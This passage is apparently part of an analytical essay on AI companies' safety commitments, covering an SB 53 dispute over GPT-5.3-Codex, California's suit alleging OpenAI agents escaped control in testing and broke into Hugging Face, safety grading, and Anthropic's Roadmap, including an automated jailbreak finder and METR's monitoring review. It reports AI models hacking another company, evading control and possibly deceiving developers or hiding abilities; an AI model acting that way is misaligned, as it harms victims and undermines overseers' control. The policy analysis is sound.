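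The study can't show whether companies kept precise promises better than vague ones. Some fairly concrete promises did well and others badly. All 16 companies had joined a forum for sharing safety information, but half of them scored zero on bounties for outsiders. Only two could show that they had kept the very vague promise to empower their trust and safety teams. The researchers also scored vague promises leniently. For example, Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

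A company's own interests may predict its scores better than the wording of its commitments does. For example, every company reported what its models could do, which also advertises the models.

The study has clearer evidence that vague wording makes commitments harder to check. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and question, and they agreed on 76 percent. Two people guessing at random would have agreed on about half. Wang and colleagues name ambiguous wording as a core source of the disagreements. If people who have studied the text closely disagree this often, a company accused of breaking its word can easily dispute the accusation.

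### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to follow their own published frameworks. The first public accusation that a company had broken this rule came within six weeks, and it depended on the meaning of a few words.

On 5 February, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its new model for programmers. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), a model is High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for instance by carrying out a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target by itself. OpenAI used three tests as warning signs: professional hacking puzzles, known flaws in web applications, and complete attacks on a simulated network. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first OpenAI model to pass all three. OpenAI didn't regard this as proof that the model was High, but treated it as High because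 it couldn't rule that out.

So the threshold worked, and the dispute was about which safeguards it triggered. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that OpenAI had added protections against people who might misuse the model for hacking. But its framework also called for safeguards against the model itself, in case it deceived its developers, sabotaged safety research or hid its abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI didn't appear to have put these in place before the release, and that this broke the law.

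OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the extra safeguards were needed only when High cybersecurity capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It had tried to clarify this in the system card released with GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI believed the model lacked that autonomy and so didn't need the safeguards. It based this on proxy tests and the judgment of its own experts, including its Safety Advisory Group.

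Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me".

OpenAI's position is weak even if its reading of the framework is correct. The framework lists long-range autonomy for further research and sets no High level for it, and OpenAI has acknowledged that it has no definitive way to assess this capability. OpenAI treated the model as dangerous at hacking because it couldn't rule the danger out, yet it treated the model as safe on autonomy, where it was also uncertain. The Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. If OpenAI had applied the same standard of proof to both capabilities, it would probably have needed the extra safeguards under its own interpretation.

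OpenAI could also easily have avoided the dispute by changing the sentence before releasing the model, because SB 53 lets companies revise their frameworks. Critics could then have complained only that the new rule was too lax. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little.

There is no evidence that the missing safeguards led to any harm. The models that broke into Hugging Face that July were different ones.

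OpenAI's specific commitment made it easier to hold to account at first. The Midas Project, a small nonprofit, used public documents to find a possible breach, and the national press was covering it within five days of the model's release. That would have been impossible if OpenAI had promised only to take cybersecurity seriously. But the Midas Project could not prove that the model was autonomous enough to need the safeguards, or make OpenAI add them.

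### What California has done since

The state does have that power. In February, the Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. It has taken no publicly known action over GPT-5.3-Codex. It did take OpenAI to court nine months later, over the break-in at Hugging Face.

Other states had moved sooner. On 3 August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 colleagues, not including California's, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. They told the company to preserve its records and stop testing its models on advanced hacking until it could do so safely. They also noted that OpenAI had learned its models were responsible only after Hugging Face detected the intrusion and reported it to the FBI. The laws they mentioned were about consumer protection and data privacy.

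California opened its investigation in September, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, and served a subpoena at the end of that month. The California Attorney General's announcement, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), said the office was also monitoring the whole industry's compliance with state law.

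California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The cover page of the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, both far older than SB 53. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising robust monitoring and secure test environments, and that it "failed to comply with its own internal policies". He also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it answered his subpoenas with little more than blog posts, public information and redacted messages.

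OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, Barmann (2026) reports in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*. No court has ruled on any of this.

The lawsuit complicates the case for measurable promises, because California is suing over "robust monitoring" even though that is not measurable. But before July, an outsider who doubted OpenAI's monitoring could have done little more than say so. Only a two-and-a-half-day cyberattack on another company showed how bad the monitoring was. With a precise commitment, the state can act as soon as the company falls short, without waiting for an accident. That matters a lot when the risk could kill thousands of people.

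If OpenAI had made a precise promise, such as to monitor 99 percent of its test runs, someone would still have needed the company's own records to check it. If Bonta's account is right, even a subpoena hasn't produced detailed records of the incidents.

### A lawsuit over the 20 percent pledge

A precise number also gives a court something definite to order. In Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, Tamlyn Hunt, a scholar who lives in Hawaii, describes a federal lawsuit he filed in 2025. He wants the court to stop OpenAI from offering its products in Hawaii until the company adopts safety measures it has endorsed. One of these is restoring the pledge, which he describes as a fifth of OpenAI's resources for alignment and safety work.

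Hunt's version differs somewhat from OpenAI's actual pledge, which was tied to the computing power the company had in 2023. A court enforcing that wording might order very little. OpenAI also maintains that it is still honouring the pledge, so it could answer that there is nothing to restore. Hunt's version is probably closer to how most people understood the pledge, but a judge would have to start from the text.

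Hunt's four legal claims are that ChatGPT is a defective product, that OpenAI designed it negligently, that OpenAI failed to warn of its risks, and that ChatGPT is a public nuisance. He does not claim that OpenAI broke a promise, which is understandable because a promise to the public is hard to enforce as a contract when nobody gave anything in return. In his case, the 20 percent figure is evidence of what OpenAI once considered responsible.

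OpenAI first responded that regulating AI is a "political question" for Congress and the president. That objection would make the wording of the pledge irrelevant, so a numerical target wouldn't help a plaintiff overcome it.

### Grading the companies

Where courts are slow or unwilling, embarrassment is the main cost that outsiders can impose. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, grades companies on their safety practices about twice a year. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, seven experts reviewed nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Nobody did well:

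| Company | Overall grade | Score out of 4.3 | Grade for safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F |

The institute complains that even the leading companies' frameworks "sometimes lack quantitative thresholds", independent audits and clear rules about who decides. It advises Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to make theirs measurable. It finds that all four companies have weakened or abandoned promises to pause if their models approach dangerous levels.

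But a company can set a numerical limit and still get a poor grade. xAI got a D for its framework, even though the framework still had its limit on lying, one of the clearest numerical rules in the industry, when the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June. The index faults xAI for having no procedure that connects a breached threshold to a decision about release. The criticism is fair, because xAI had already released a coding model that far exceeded the limit.

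An index like this could become a target itself, because companies can easily satisfy some indicators without making a model any safer. They get credit for signing codes of practice, publishing documents and answering the institute's own survey. The institute also leaves out some important practices that outsiders can't see, including what companies spend on protecting their model weights, and it has to assume that official reports are truthful.

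Raising a company's grade for information sharing by two full letters would add only about a third of a point to its overall score, which is the average of six areas. Meta would go from 1.32 to about 1.65, which is still a D+. The experts also decide for themselves how much each indicator matters, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so a company can't easily work out which improvements would raise its score most. These are good defences against gaming, but they make the grades harder for outsiders to check. For example, OpenAI fell from C+ to C with a score only 0.02 short of a C+, and no outsider can tell whose judgment made the difference.

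The panel's independence matters for the same reason. The institute says it chose people without conflicts of interest, and most are professors. One is the president of Encode, whose general counsel had publicly disputed OpenAI's account of GPT-5.3-Codex a few months earlier. As one of seven panelists, she can't decide a grade alone, but a company that wanted to dismiss its result could point to her.

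Companies show little sign so far of trying to improve their grades in the index. xAI failed to return the survey for the first time since the index began, and fell from fourth place to seventh. Meta rose from sixth to fourth after publishing a fuller framework, but Californian and European legal deadlines gave it a stronger reason to do that than a grade did. The index probably matters too little to companies to distort what they do, which also limits its power to hold them to account.

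### What happened when companies missed their emissions targets

Corporate climate pledges show what can happen when nobody enforces precise promises. Many companies promised to cut their greenhouse gas emissions by a set percentage by 2020, and reported their progress to CDP, a nonprofit that collects environmental data. In *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, published in Nature Climate Change in 2025, Xiaoyan Jiang, Shawn Kim and Shirley Lu traced what became of these targets at 1,041 companies.

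Of these companies, 633 (61 percent) met their targets and 88 (9 percent) missed them. The other 320 (31 percent) stopped reporting on their targets without disclosing the results. If half of those 320 had failed, the true failure rate would be 24 percent, and if all of them had, it would be 39 percent. It was apparently easier for a company to stop reporting than to admit that it had missed its target.

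Jiang, Kim and Lu then looked for consequences and found almost none. Companies that missed their targets suffered no significant fall in their share price, no worse press coverage, no lower environmental ratings, and no increase in environmental proposals from shareholders. Yet their press coverage and ratings had improved when they first announced the targets.

These targets were at least as measurable as anything in an AI company's framework, with a number, a date and a shared place to report. That wasn't enough, because hardly anyone checked, and those who could have imposed penalties didn't.

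The comparison has limits. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI, and journalists follow them closely. When OpenAI fell short on its computing pledge, the press found out within a year and senators wrote to ask about it. An AI company would find it harder to quietly drop a famous promise than a manufacturer would to drop one of a thousand emissions targets. But it might be able to drop an obscure one, such as a promise to test after every sixfold increase in computing power. The study also can't show whether companies with vaguer climate promises did any better or worse, and the pandemic, which cut emissions in 2020, may have helped many of the 633 succeed.

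### Do exact promises teach companies to promise less?

A company that gets into trouble over a precise promise may well make a vaguer one next time, and its competitors may do the same. Companies' records seem to fit this. xAI has dropped its limit on lying, Google DeepMind now promises to test its models "regularly", and the four companies in the index have softened their promises to pause.

But legal risk doesn't explain much of this. Google DeepMind and OpenAI dropped their testing schedules in February and April 2025, months before California's governor signed SB 53. xAI kept its limit for six months after the law took effect. Technical change and competition are at least as plausible explanations for these retreats.

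The penalties are also small. SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for any company large enough to face its main duties. If such a company thinks it has a 20 percent chance of breaking a promise once, its expected fine is at most $200,000, which is trivial compared with the goodwill that a bold safety promise can bring. The emissions study suggests that companies will promise too much under these conditions.

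Lawsuits may have a stronger effect, and one filed in November could discourage companies from being candid as well as from making promises. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four advocacy groups, including Public Citizen, sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Much of their evidence comes from the companies' own warnings. They quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who estimated a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly". They also cite Anthropic's statement to prospective investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

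A company that had kept quiet about these risks would have given the plaintiffs less to use. Anthropic already has to tell investors about serious risks, but nothing obliges a chief executive to give a numerical estimate of the risk of catastrophe. If companies decide to stop giving such estimates, the public loses information it can't easily get elsewhere, which seems a greater loss than a few weakened promises.

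How much it matters when a company promises less depends on whether the larger promise would have changed what the company did. OpenAI's computing pledge seems to have shifted very few chips to safety research. If OpenAI had promised 2 percent in 2023 instead of 20, that research would probably have gone much the same, and the researchers it recruited would have known better what to expect. But Anthropic's ASL-3 standard led the company to build filters and hire security staff. If fear of a lawsuit had kept Anthropic from writing that standard, its models would probably have been easier to misuse.

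A company can't soften a duty that the law sets for everyone. In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against a year earlier. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports that OpenAI wanted the law to make developers monitor their models for serious incidents during training and testing, and meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI had just started paying for such measures itself, so it had an interest in making its competitors pay too. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the cost could create a "moat" around established developers, though he thought the protections might still be necessary. In 2025, OpenAI had itself warned California's governor that early-stage companies often can't absorb the cost of complying.

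## Do published goals without penalties work better than binding thresholds?

In February 2026, Anthropic replaced most of its binding thresholds with published goals that carry no penalty. It had used the old system for almost two and a half years, so the change allows a rough comparison within one company.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risks acceptable. Many readers took this as a promise to pause if the safeguards weren't ready. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped that language and divided safeguards into two lists. The first covers what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors, such as maintaining its ASL-3 filters and security. The second covers what the whole industry would have to do to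 keep catastrophic risks low, including protecting the most capable models from theft by states. Anthropic says it will campaign for the industry list but can't commit to following it alone. It argues that if careful companies paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

Under the new policy, Anthropic still promises a delay in two situations, both involving a model that could double the pace of AI progress. It will delay if it has a clear lead and can't yet make a strong argument that the risks are contained. It will also delay if all its competitors at that level can make such an argument and its own safeguards are worse than theirs. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that this leaves out the most likely situation, a close race against a competitor with worse safety measures.

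Anthropic also added Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap. Risk Reports, due every three to six months, assess the overall risk from its models, including some it hasn't released, and explain whether the benefits justify that risk. A worrying report doesn't automatically stop a release. The Roadmap lists dated goals that Anthropic calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, keeps both.

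### The case for achievable goals

Holden Karnofsky, who led the redesign, argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that a public goal pushes a company hardest when it is ambitious but achievable. The old policy based its requirements on what would make the risk low, whether or not Anthropic could meet them. Strong protection against jailbreaks turned out to be achievable, but protection against state-backed hackers did not, and Karnofsky says the urgency disappeared. Staff could try long shots that would probably waste resources, or make small improvements and hope the requirement wouldn't apply soon. He says he similarly runs a faster 5K when he aims for a personal record than when he aims for a world record.

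He also wants goals that would still be worth reaching if circumstances changed. When his team drafted the Roadmap, they asked the people who would do the work whether it was feasible, and tried to imagine situations in which Anthropic would regret committing to it.

Karnofsky thinks most of the pressure under the old policy came from everyone knowing that the company's leaders had publicly backed a goal, so that anyone who endangered it met resistance. He doubts that the threat of a pause contributed much. Embarrassment, annoyed executives and bad performance reviews could create the same pressure without a threat to stop training models. But he calls it "very much an open question" whether the Roadmap will be as powerful as the old commitments.

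Goal-setting research supports his argument about achievable goals. The most direct evidence comes from stretch-goal experiments, in which more students cheated when goals were very high. The research offers less evidence about removing penalties, because the students couldn't rewrite their goals halfway through, whereas Anthropic can rewrite its own.

Whether the freedom to drop goals helps depends on how often a company would misuse it. Suppose that finishing a good goal adds 10 units of safety and finishing a bad one subtracts 10. If 70 percent of goals are good, a company that has to finish all of them gains an average of 4 units per goal. A company that can drop goals does better if it drops all the bad ones and fewer than about 43 percent of the good ones. If 90 percent of goals are good, that limit falls to about 11 percent. Flexibility is therefore most useful when a company is unsure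 what to promise, which is also Karnofsky's view. Binding rules are better suited to safeguards that are already well understood.

### The Roadmap's record

Anthropic set eight goals in February. Anthropic (2026) logs each change on its Roadmap page with a date and usually a reason, and Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) keeps the original wording of goals the company has since completed, changed or retired. Mowshowitz copied six of the deadlines into his newsletter in April, and they match Anthropic's record, so the company doesn't seem to have moved any of those six without logging it.

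| Goal set in February 2026 | Target date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Begin one to three "moonshot" security projects | 1 April 2026 | Anthropic announced two on 2 April |
| Write an internal report on data retention | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March, with no dated goal to follow it |
| Publish policy proposals | 1 July 2026 | Anthropic declared the goal met on 8 July |
| Keep Claude's training in line with its constitution, and test its alignment | 1 October 2026 | Partly met, then retired on 19 October |
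| Find jailbreaks at least as well as outside bounty hunters | 1 January 2027 | Completed on 6 October 2026 |
| Investigate attacks automatically | 1 January 2027 | Not yet due |
| Record and analyse all critical AI development inside the company | 1 January 2027 | Not yet due |
| Improve security across the board | 1 July 2027 | Not yet due; Anthropic added two areas in October |

This record looks good partly because several of the early goals were easy. Anthropic had said it was "highly confident" it would start the moonshots and finish the retention report, and neither goal required it to make anything safer by the deadline.

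### The jailbreak finder

The goal for red-teaming (attacking your own system to find its weaknesses) was harder. Anthropic promised a method of finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological weapons filters that would match or exceed the "current collective abilities" of everyone in its bounty programme. It was only moderately confident of succeeding.

Anthropic built an automated system and tried it on eight questions from the bounty programme against three generations of the company's filters, for a total of 24 pairs of question and filter. The system's result beat the best that any human had submitted between April and September in 23 pairs and tied it in the other. The system took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks or months.

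This looks like a success, almost three months early. The best human submission is a demanding standard because hundreds of people competed to produce it. But the test covered only biological weapons filters, although the goal included chemical weapons. Beating the best submission is also different from matching everyone's collective ability. A crowd might find twenty different weaknesses while the system finds one very good one, and Anthropic would want to know about all twenty. The 24 pairs also reuse the same eight questions, and a trick that beats one generation of filters may well beat the next, so the pairs provide less evidence than 24 independent tests would.

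Anthropic itself judged that the system's findings were more substantial overall, and it announced the result in a short summary with a longer post to follow. The original purpose was to prepare for attackers more sophisticated than bounty hunters, including state-sponsored teams. Beating the bounty hunters doesn't show that Anthropic is ready for those attackers.

The goal was well designed as an incentive, though. It is close to a learning goal, with the usual drawback that it doesn't require Anthropic to fix what the team finds. Anthropic also says it will set new goals whenever it meets old ones, but the goals it added in October concern security and policy, not misuse.

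### The security moonshots

In April, Anthropic chose two long-term security projects. One was a small prototype of how the company would work under extreme security, with isolated networks and matching physical controls. Its first phase, due on 15 May, was a list of the necessary components and a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines. The other project, due on 30 September, was a prototype of "provable inference", a way of signing a model's outputs so that others can verify which weights produced them.

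On 5 May, ten days before the first deadline, Anthropic postponed it to 30 September. It said it needed the staff for its across-the-board security work, where it expected greater benefits. It had also come to doubt that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years.

This is the best evidence in the Roadmap for useful flexibility. The across-the-board work is the ordinary security work that Karnofsky feared the old policy had neglected. A binding deadline in May would have kept people studying an idea the company already doubted. Outsiders can't confirm that the staff moved, and a company that was simply running late could have given the same explanation. But Anthropic announced the change before the deadline and gave a new date. It says it finished on that date, though it didn't report the results until 19 October.

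The results were mixed. Anthropic says it "broadly achieved the substantive components" of the secure-environment goal. It built prototype environments to find out how much they would slow down work, listed the controls it needed, and began introducing them. It mostly left out the physical controls "in favor of other work". Anthropic probably met the wording of the first phase, which required only a list and an analysis. But the project as announced included physical controls, and a network meant to withstand the best-resourced attackers isn't very secure if they can physically reach the machines. Anthropic added physical security at data centres to its across-the-board goal on the same day, so it may have moved that work rather than abandoned it.

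It describes the output-signing goal as both "broadly achieved" and achieved "in full", which is hard to interpret. The prototype runs on Anthropic's production systems, and signing the company's internal traffic has already caught one rare, harmless fault. Anthropic now calls the project "inference verification" because it thinks it can get strong assurance in several ways. The change is reasonable, but strong assurance is a weaker claim than "provable".

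### The data-retention report

Anthropic offers many customers "zero data retention", which protects their confidential information but makes misuse harder to detect. It promised to write an internal report on the problem by 1 April. In the summary of the goal, it said it would then set new Roadmap goals based on the report, but the details allowed it to either publish a new goal within six weeks or announce that it wouldn't.

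Anthropic finished the report three days early and announced on 5 May that there would be no new goal. It therefore met the detailed requirements but not the commitment in the summary.

Anthropic said it was already working on a major project to improve retention for certain future models, and that "other internal processes" would keep the work moving. That may be true, and a public date adds little to a project that is already going well. But Anthropic had justified the Roadmap as a way to force through work that conflicts with commercial priorities. Retention rules can create such a conflict because customers who want their data deleted may leave. Without a date, nobody outside the company can tell whether the project is late. Anthropic had designed the goal from the start so that it would be easy to abandon.

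### The retired alignment goal

Claude's constitution is a public document describing how Anthropic wants its models to behave. The alignment goal was to keep the public version up to date, check training data against it, use interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) in alignment assessments, and thoroughly test the company's own arguments that its models are safe.

Anthropic made the first part easier to meet in July. It had promised to update the public constitution within 90 days of relevant internal changes, and now promises to do so within 90 days of deploying a model trained on the new text. Anthropic called this a clarification. The new rule is sensible because the public learns little from a draft that no deployed model uses, but it also gives the company more time.

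On 19 October, eighteen days after the deadline, Anthropic reported that it had kept the constitution current and included interpretability evidence in all its recent system cards. It had tried the check on training data, found nothing its existing reviews had missed, and stopped running it routinely. Another run on a sample also found nothing. Dropping a redundant check frees people for better work. But the check was meant to find only problems Claude could detect, so finding nothing is weak evidence about any flaw Claude shares or fails to recognise.

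The clearest shortfall was in testing the safety arguments. One way to test them is to deliberately train a model to misbehave and see whether the company's assessments catch it. Anthropic did some of this work and published the findings, "though not as extensively as we had intended". It then retired the whole goal while it considers which alignment goals would be most effective.

Of all the changes, this one looks most like dropping a goal because it wasn't met. Anthropic had said it would try to avoid weakening goals "because we simply can't execute". It was open about the shortfall and may yet publish something better, but it could have kept the unfinished testing on the Roadmap with a new date. The only public goal left for alignment is the rule about updating the constitution. The same page still lists systematic alignment audits among the measures Anthropic expects to have in place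 by the time AI can automate research, which it thinks could happen as soon as early 2027.

### Who grades the results

Williams and Freund, the GovAI researchers who analysed the new policy, complain that Anthropic is "grading its own homework" because it sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. The Roadmap's record supports this. Anyone can read the policy proposals, the constitution and the system cards, but the public must rely on Anthropic's own account of the jailbreak finder, the retention report and the security prototypes. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could commit to a minimum level of staffing or investment for its safety goals. That would at least make it harder to keep a goal in the Roadmap while nobody works on it.

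One check is that all full-time employees can see the unredacted Roadmap, and some would presumably object to a false claim. Another is outside review, but the policy requires it for a Risk Report only if the report both covers a model that could double the pace of AI progress and omits information that matters for judging the risk. In April, Anthropic also authorized its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have powers over the company's board, to request an outside review and approve the reviewers.

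The day after Anthropic retired its alignment goal, METR published a review of the misalignment section in the company's August *Risk Report* (2026). The review shows why outside checks matter. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had not finished testing its own safety arguments, work that was meant to find this kind of weakness.

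### Did Anthropic break its word?

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the old policy bound the company. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes an exchange in which the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger told a critic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear" and that the critic must not have read the policy. Habryka compares the policy change to a website promising never to share private messages, then amending the promise and sharing them.

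Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he complains that people had relied on it. He says some told him it was vital to beat China. When he warned that China would steal the models, they dismissed the warning because Anthropic had committed to stopping state hackers. If Anthropic had admitted earlier that it couldn't do this, these people might have chosen a different strategy.

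Mowshowitz gives Anthropic credit for announcing the change before it had to break the old rules. But he argues that public anger enforced the old commitments, and that aspirational goals don't create enough fear of looking terrible. This is a problem for Karnofsky's theory, which relies on embarrassment, because a company that has survived the criticism for dropping its most famous promise has little to fear from missing a deadline for a prototype.

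Karnofsky replies that the policy always allowed revisions and that he never saw a unilateral pause as its aim, though he accepts that Anthropic is responsible for giving that impression. Hubinger says he was explaining where the policy's lines were, not promising that they would never move. Drake Thomas, another employee, says that the first version's text and many employees' statements made the commitments sound much more ironclad than they were, and that this "reflected pretty poor judgement".

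Williams and Freund also disliked the change at first but came to accept it. They thought Anthropic had three options: pause and fall behind, keep the promise and rely on its escape clause, or drop the promise openly. They preferred the third. They still worry that other companies will weaken their commitments without adding anything in return.

The old wording permitted the change, but people had good reason to expect otherwise, because Anthropic's own staff had told them so. The redesign damaged trust, partly because the company had made a promise it couldn't keep.

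### A pause that no threshold required

In November, Anthropic paused anyway. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company delayed training of its next-generation model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes it as a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Chief executive Dario Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. The company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models.

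None of the Roadmap's goals required Anthropic to slow down. The policy only left it free to pause, as an April revision had made explicit. Anthropic had no threshold in force when it slowed down, three months after OpenAI had done so in August with one in place. Anthropic's decision therefore counts against the view that a company will slow down only if a threshold forces it to.

But it is hard to hold Anthropic to the pause. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Amodei may extend it "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". Outsiders have no measure of what would satisfy him. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay announcing the delay, Amodei (2026) still calls stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe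 that nobody could build AI safely.

Investors don't seem to have minded, since Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened. In April, Mowshowitz had promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. A six-week delay that investors welcomed probably doesn't meet that test. The new policy may also have had little to do with the decision, because Anthropic was under outside pressure. More than 100 protesters had gathered at its headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and a coalition had just declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

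Less than ten months at one company is enough to show that companies don't inevitably neglect dated goals that carry no penalties, but not that the goals caused the work. Anthropic might have built its jailbreak finder anyway, and there is no similar company without a Roadmap to compare it with. The new goals are also easier to reach than the old requirements, so any improvement could come from that rather than from the lack of penalties. The old policy's clearest success was jailbreak filters, and the Roadmap's is a jailbreak finder. In both cases Anthropic had an achievable target and people who knew how to work on it, which may matter more than whether the target was binding.

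The results may also not apply to companies with fewer employees who care about safety. Karnofsky accepts that the policy's text doesn't force a company to write a good Roadmap, and hopes that outsiders will compare companies' documents and shame the companies with bad ones.

The Roadmap's harder goals are not yet due. Anthropic aims to have a system for recording and analysing all its critical AI development by 1 January 2027, the same month Amodei is due to decide whether to extend the pause. If the system isn't ready and Anthropic resumes training on schedule anyway, that would show more about how much the Roadmap constrains the company than any of the goals it has met so far.

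## How can a measurable commitment be written to limit these problems?

A speed limit of 30 miles an hour is a rule, because drivers can tell in advance whether they are obeying it. A duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard, because a court decides what speed was reasonable on a particular road only after somebody has driven on it. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares the costs of the two. Rules usually cost more to create, because somebody has to work out the right answer beforehand, while standards cost more to follow and apply, because each driver and each court has to work it out again. Kaplow therefore favoured rules for conduct that comes up often, and standards for conduct that is rare or varies a lot from case to case.

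Commitments govern things that companies do all the time, such as testing models, granting staff access to weights and releasing new versions. Good rules for these activities are therefore worth the effort of writing, even though the rarity of AI catastrophes seems to favour standards. Courts usually apply a standard only after something has gone wrong, so a standard such as "acceptable risk" helps only if someone applies it before the company trains a model further or releases it.

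*Management-Based Regulation* (2003), by Cary Coglianese and David Lazer, distinguishes rules about technology (fit this filter), outcomes (emit less than this) and management (study your hazards, write a plan and follow it). Outcome rules work well when a regulator can measure the outcome. Coglianese and Lazer recommended management rules where outcomes are hard to measure and firms differ too much for one technical fix, as in food safety. Catastrophic AI risk fits that description, so it makes sense that California requires companies to write frameworks and follow them. But companies may write the plan without acting on it. Federal rules already required refineries such as Texas City to analyse their process hazards, but hardly anyone inspected them.

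For a risk like this, the best design probably combines numerical rules for the safety work that people can count with an overall risk standard that someone outside the product team applies in advance.

### Saying exactly what to count

The easiest improvement is to define the quantity, its denominator, the period and the version of the test. OpenAI's computing pledge could be read as anything from half a percent to a fifth of its chips, an ambiguity that a paragraph of definitions would have removed.

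Defining a threshold doesn't help much when the measurement is too imprecise to show whether it has been crossed. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and conceded that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, but it didn't tell readers how close that estimate was to 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

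To handle uncertain measurements, a commitment can specify that a model counts as over the threshold unless the company shows, with a stated level of confidence, that it is under. The company then has a reason to pay for better measurements, because it can no longer proceed on an inconclusive result. The drawback is false alarms, which will be frequent if the available tests are poor.

Precise definitions also go out of date, as the rules based on effective compute did, and a company can choose the wrong thing to define.

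### Minimums and second numbers

If a company is likely to stop working on safety once it reaches a number, it can promise the number as a minimum and add a general duty. American workplace safety law does this. Employers have to follow hundreds of specific rules, but they also have a general duty to keep the workplace free of recognised hazards that could kill or seriously injure people, so an employer that follows every specific rule can still be in breach. The EU's Code of Practice has a weaker version, which is an instruction to read every measure in light of its purpose.

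The general duty brings back the vagueness that the number was supposed to remove. OpenAI and its critics couldn't agree on what a fairly specific sentence about GPT-5.3-Codex required, and they would have disagreed even more about "keep the model safe". California can also fine a company for failing to follow its own framework, so a cautious lawyer would advise leaving the general duty out. The duty is more likely to work if legislators impose it on every company.

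Reporting a second number is a better way to address the neglect of unmeasured work. Anthropic reports how often its filters block harmless requests as well as how often they stop jailbreaks. Without the figure for harmless requests, a filter that blocked everything would get a perfect score. To show whether a target is drawing effort away from other work, the second number should measure the work most likely to lose staff. For ASL-3, that might have been the time Anthropic took to repair ordinary office software.

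The company should publish this second number but probably shouldn't set a target for it. Students with two difficult goals sacrificed one of them, and a company with two difficult targets would still neglect work that neither target measures. The weakness of publishing a second number is that someone has to guess in advance which work the company will take effort from. An outside reviewer could instead choose the number at the end of each year, from records the company has to keep anyway, so that nobody knows beforehand which number to protect.

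### Tests the company cannot see in advance

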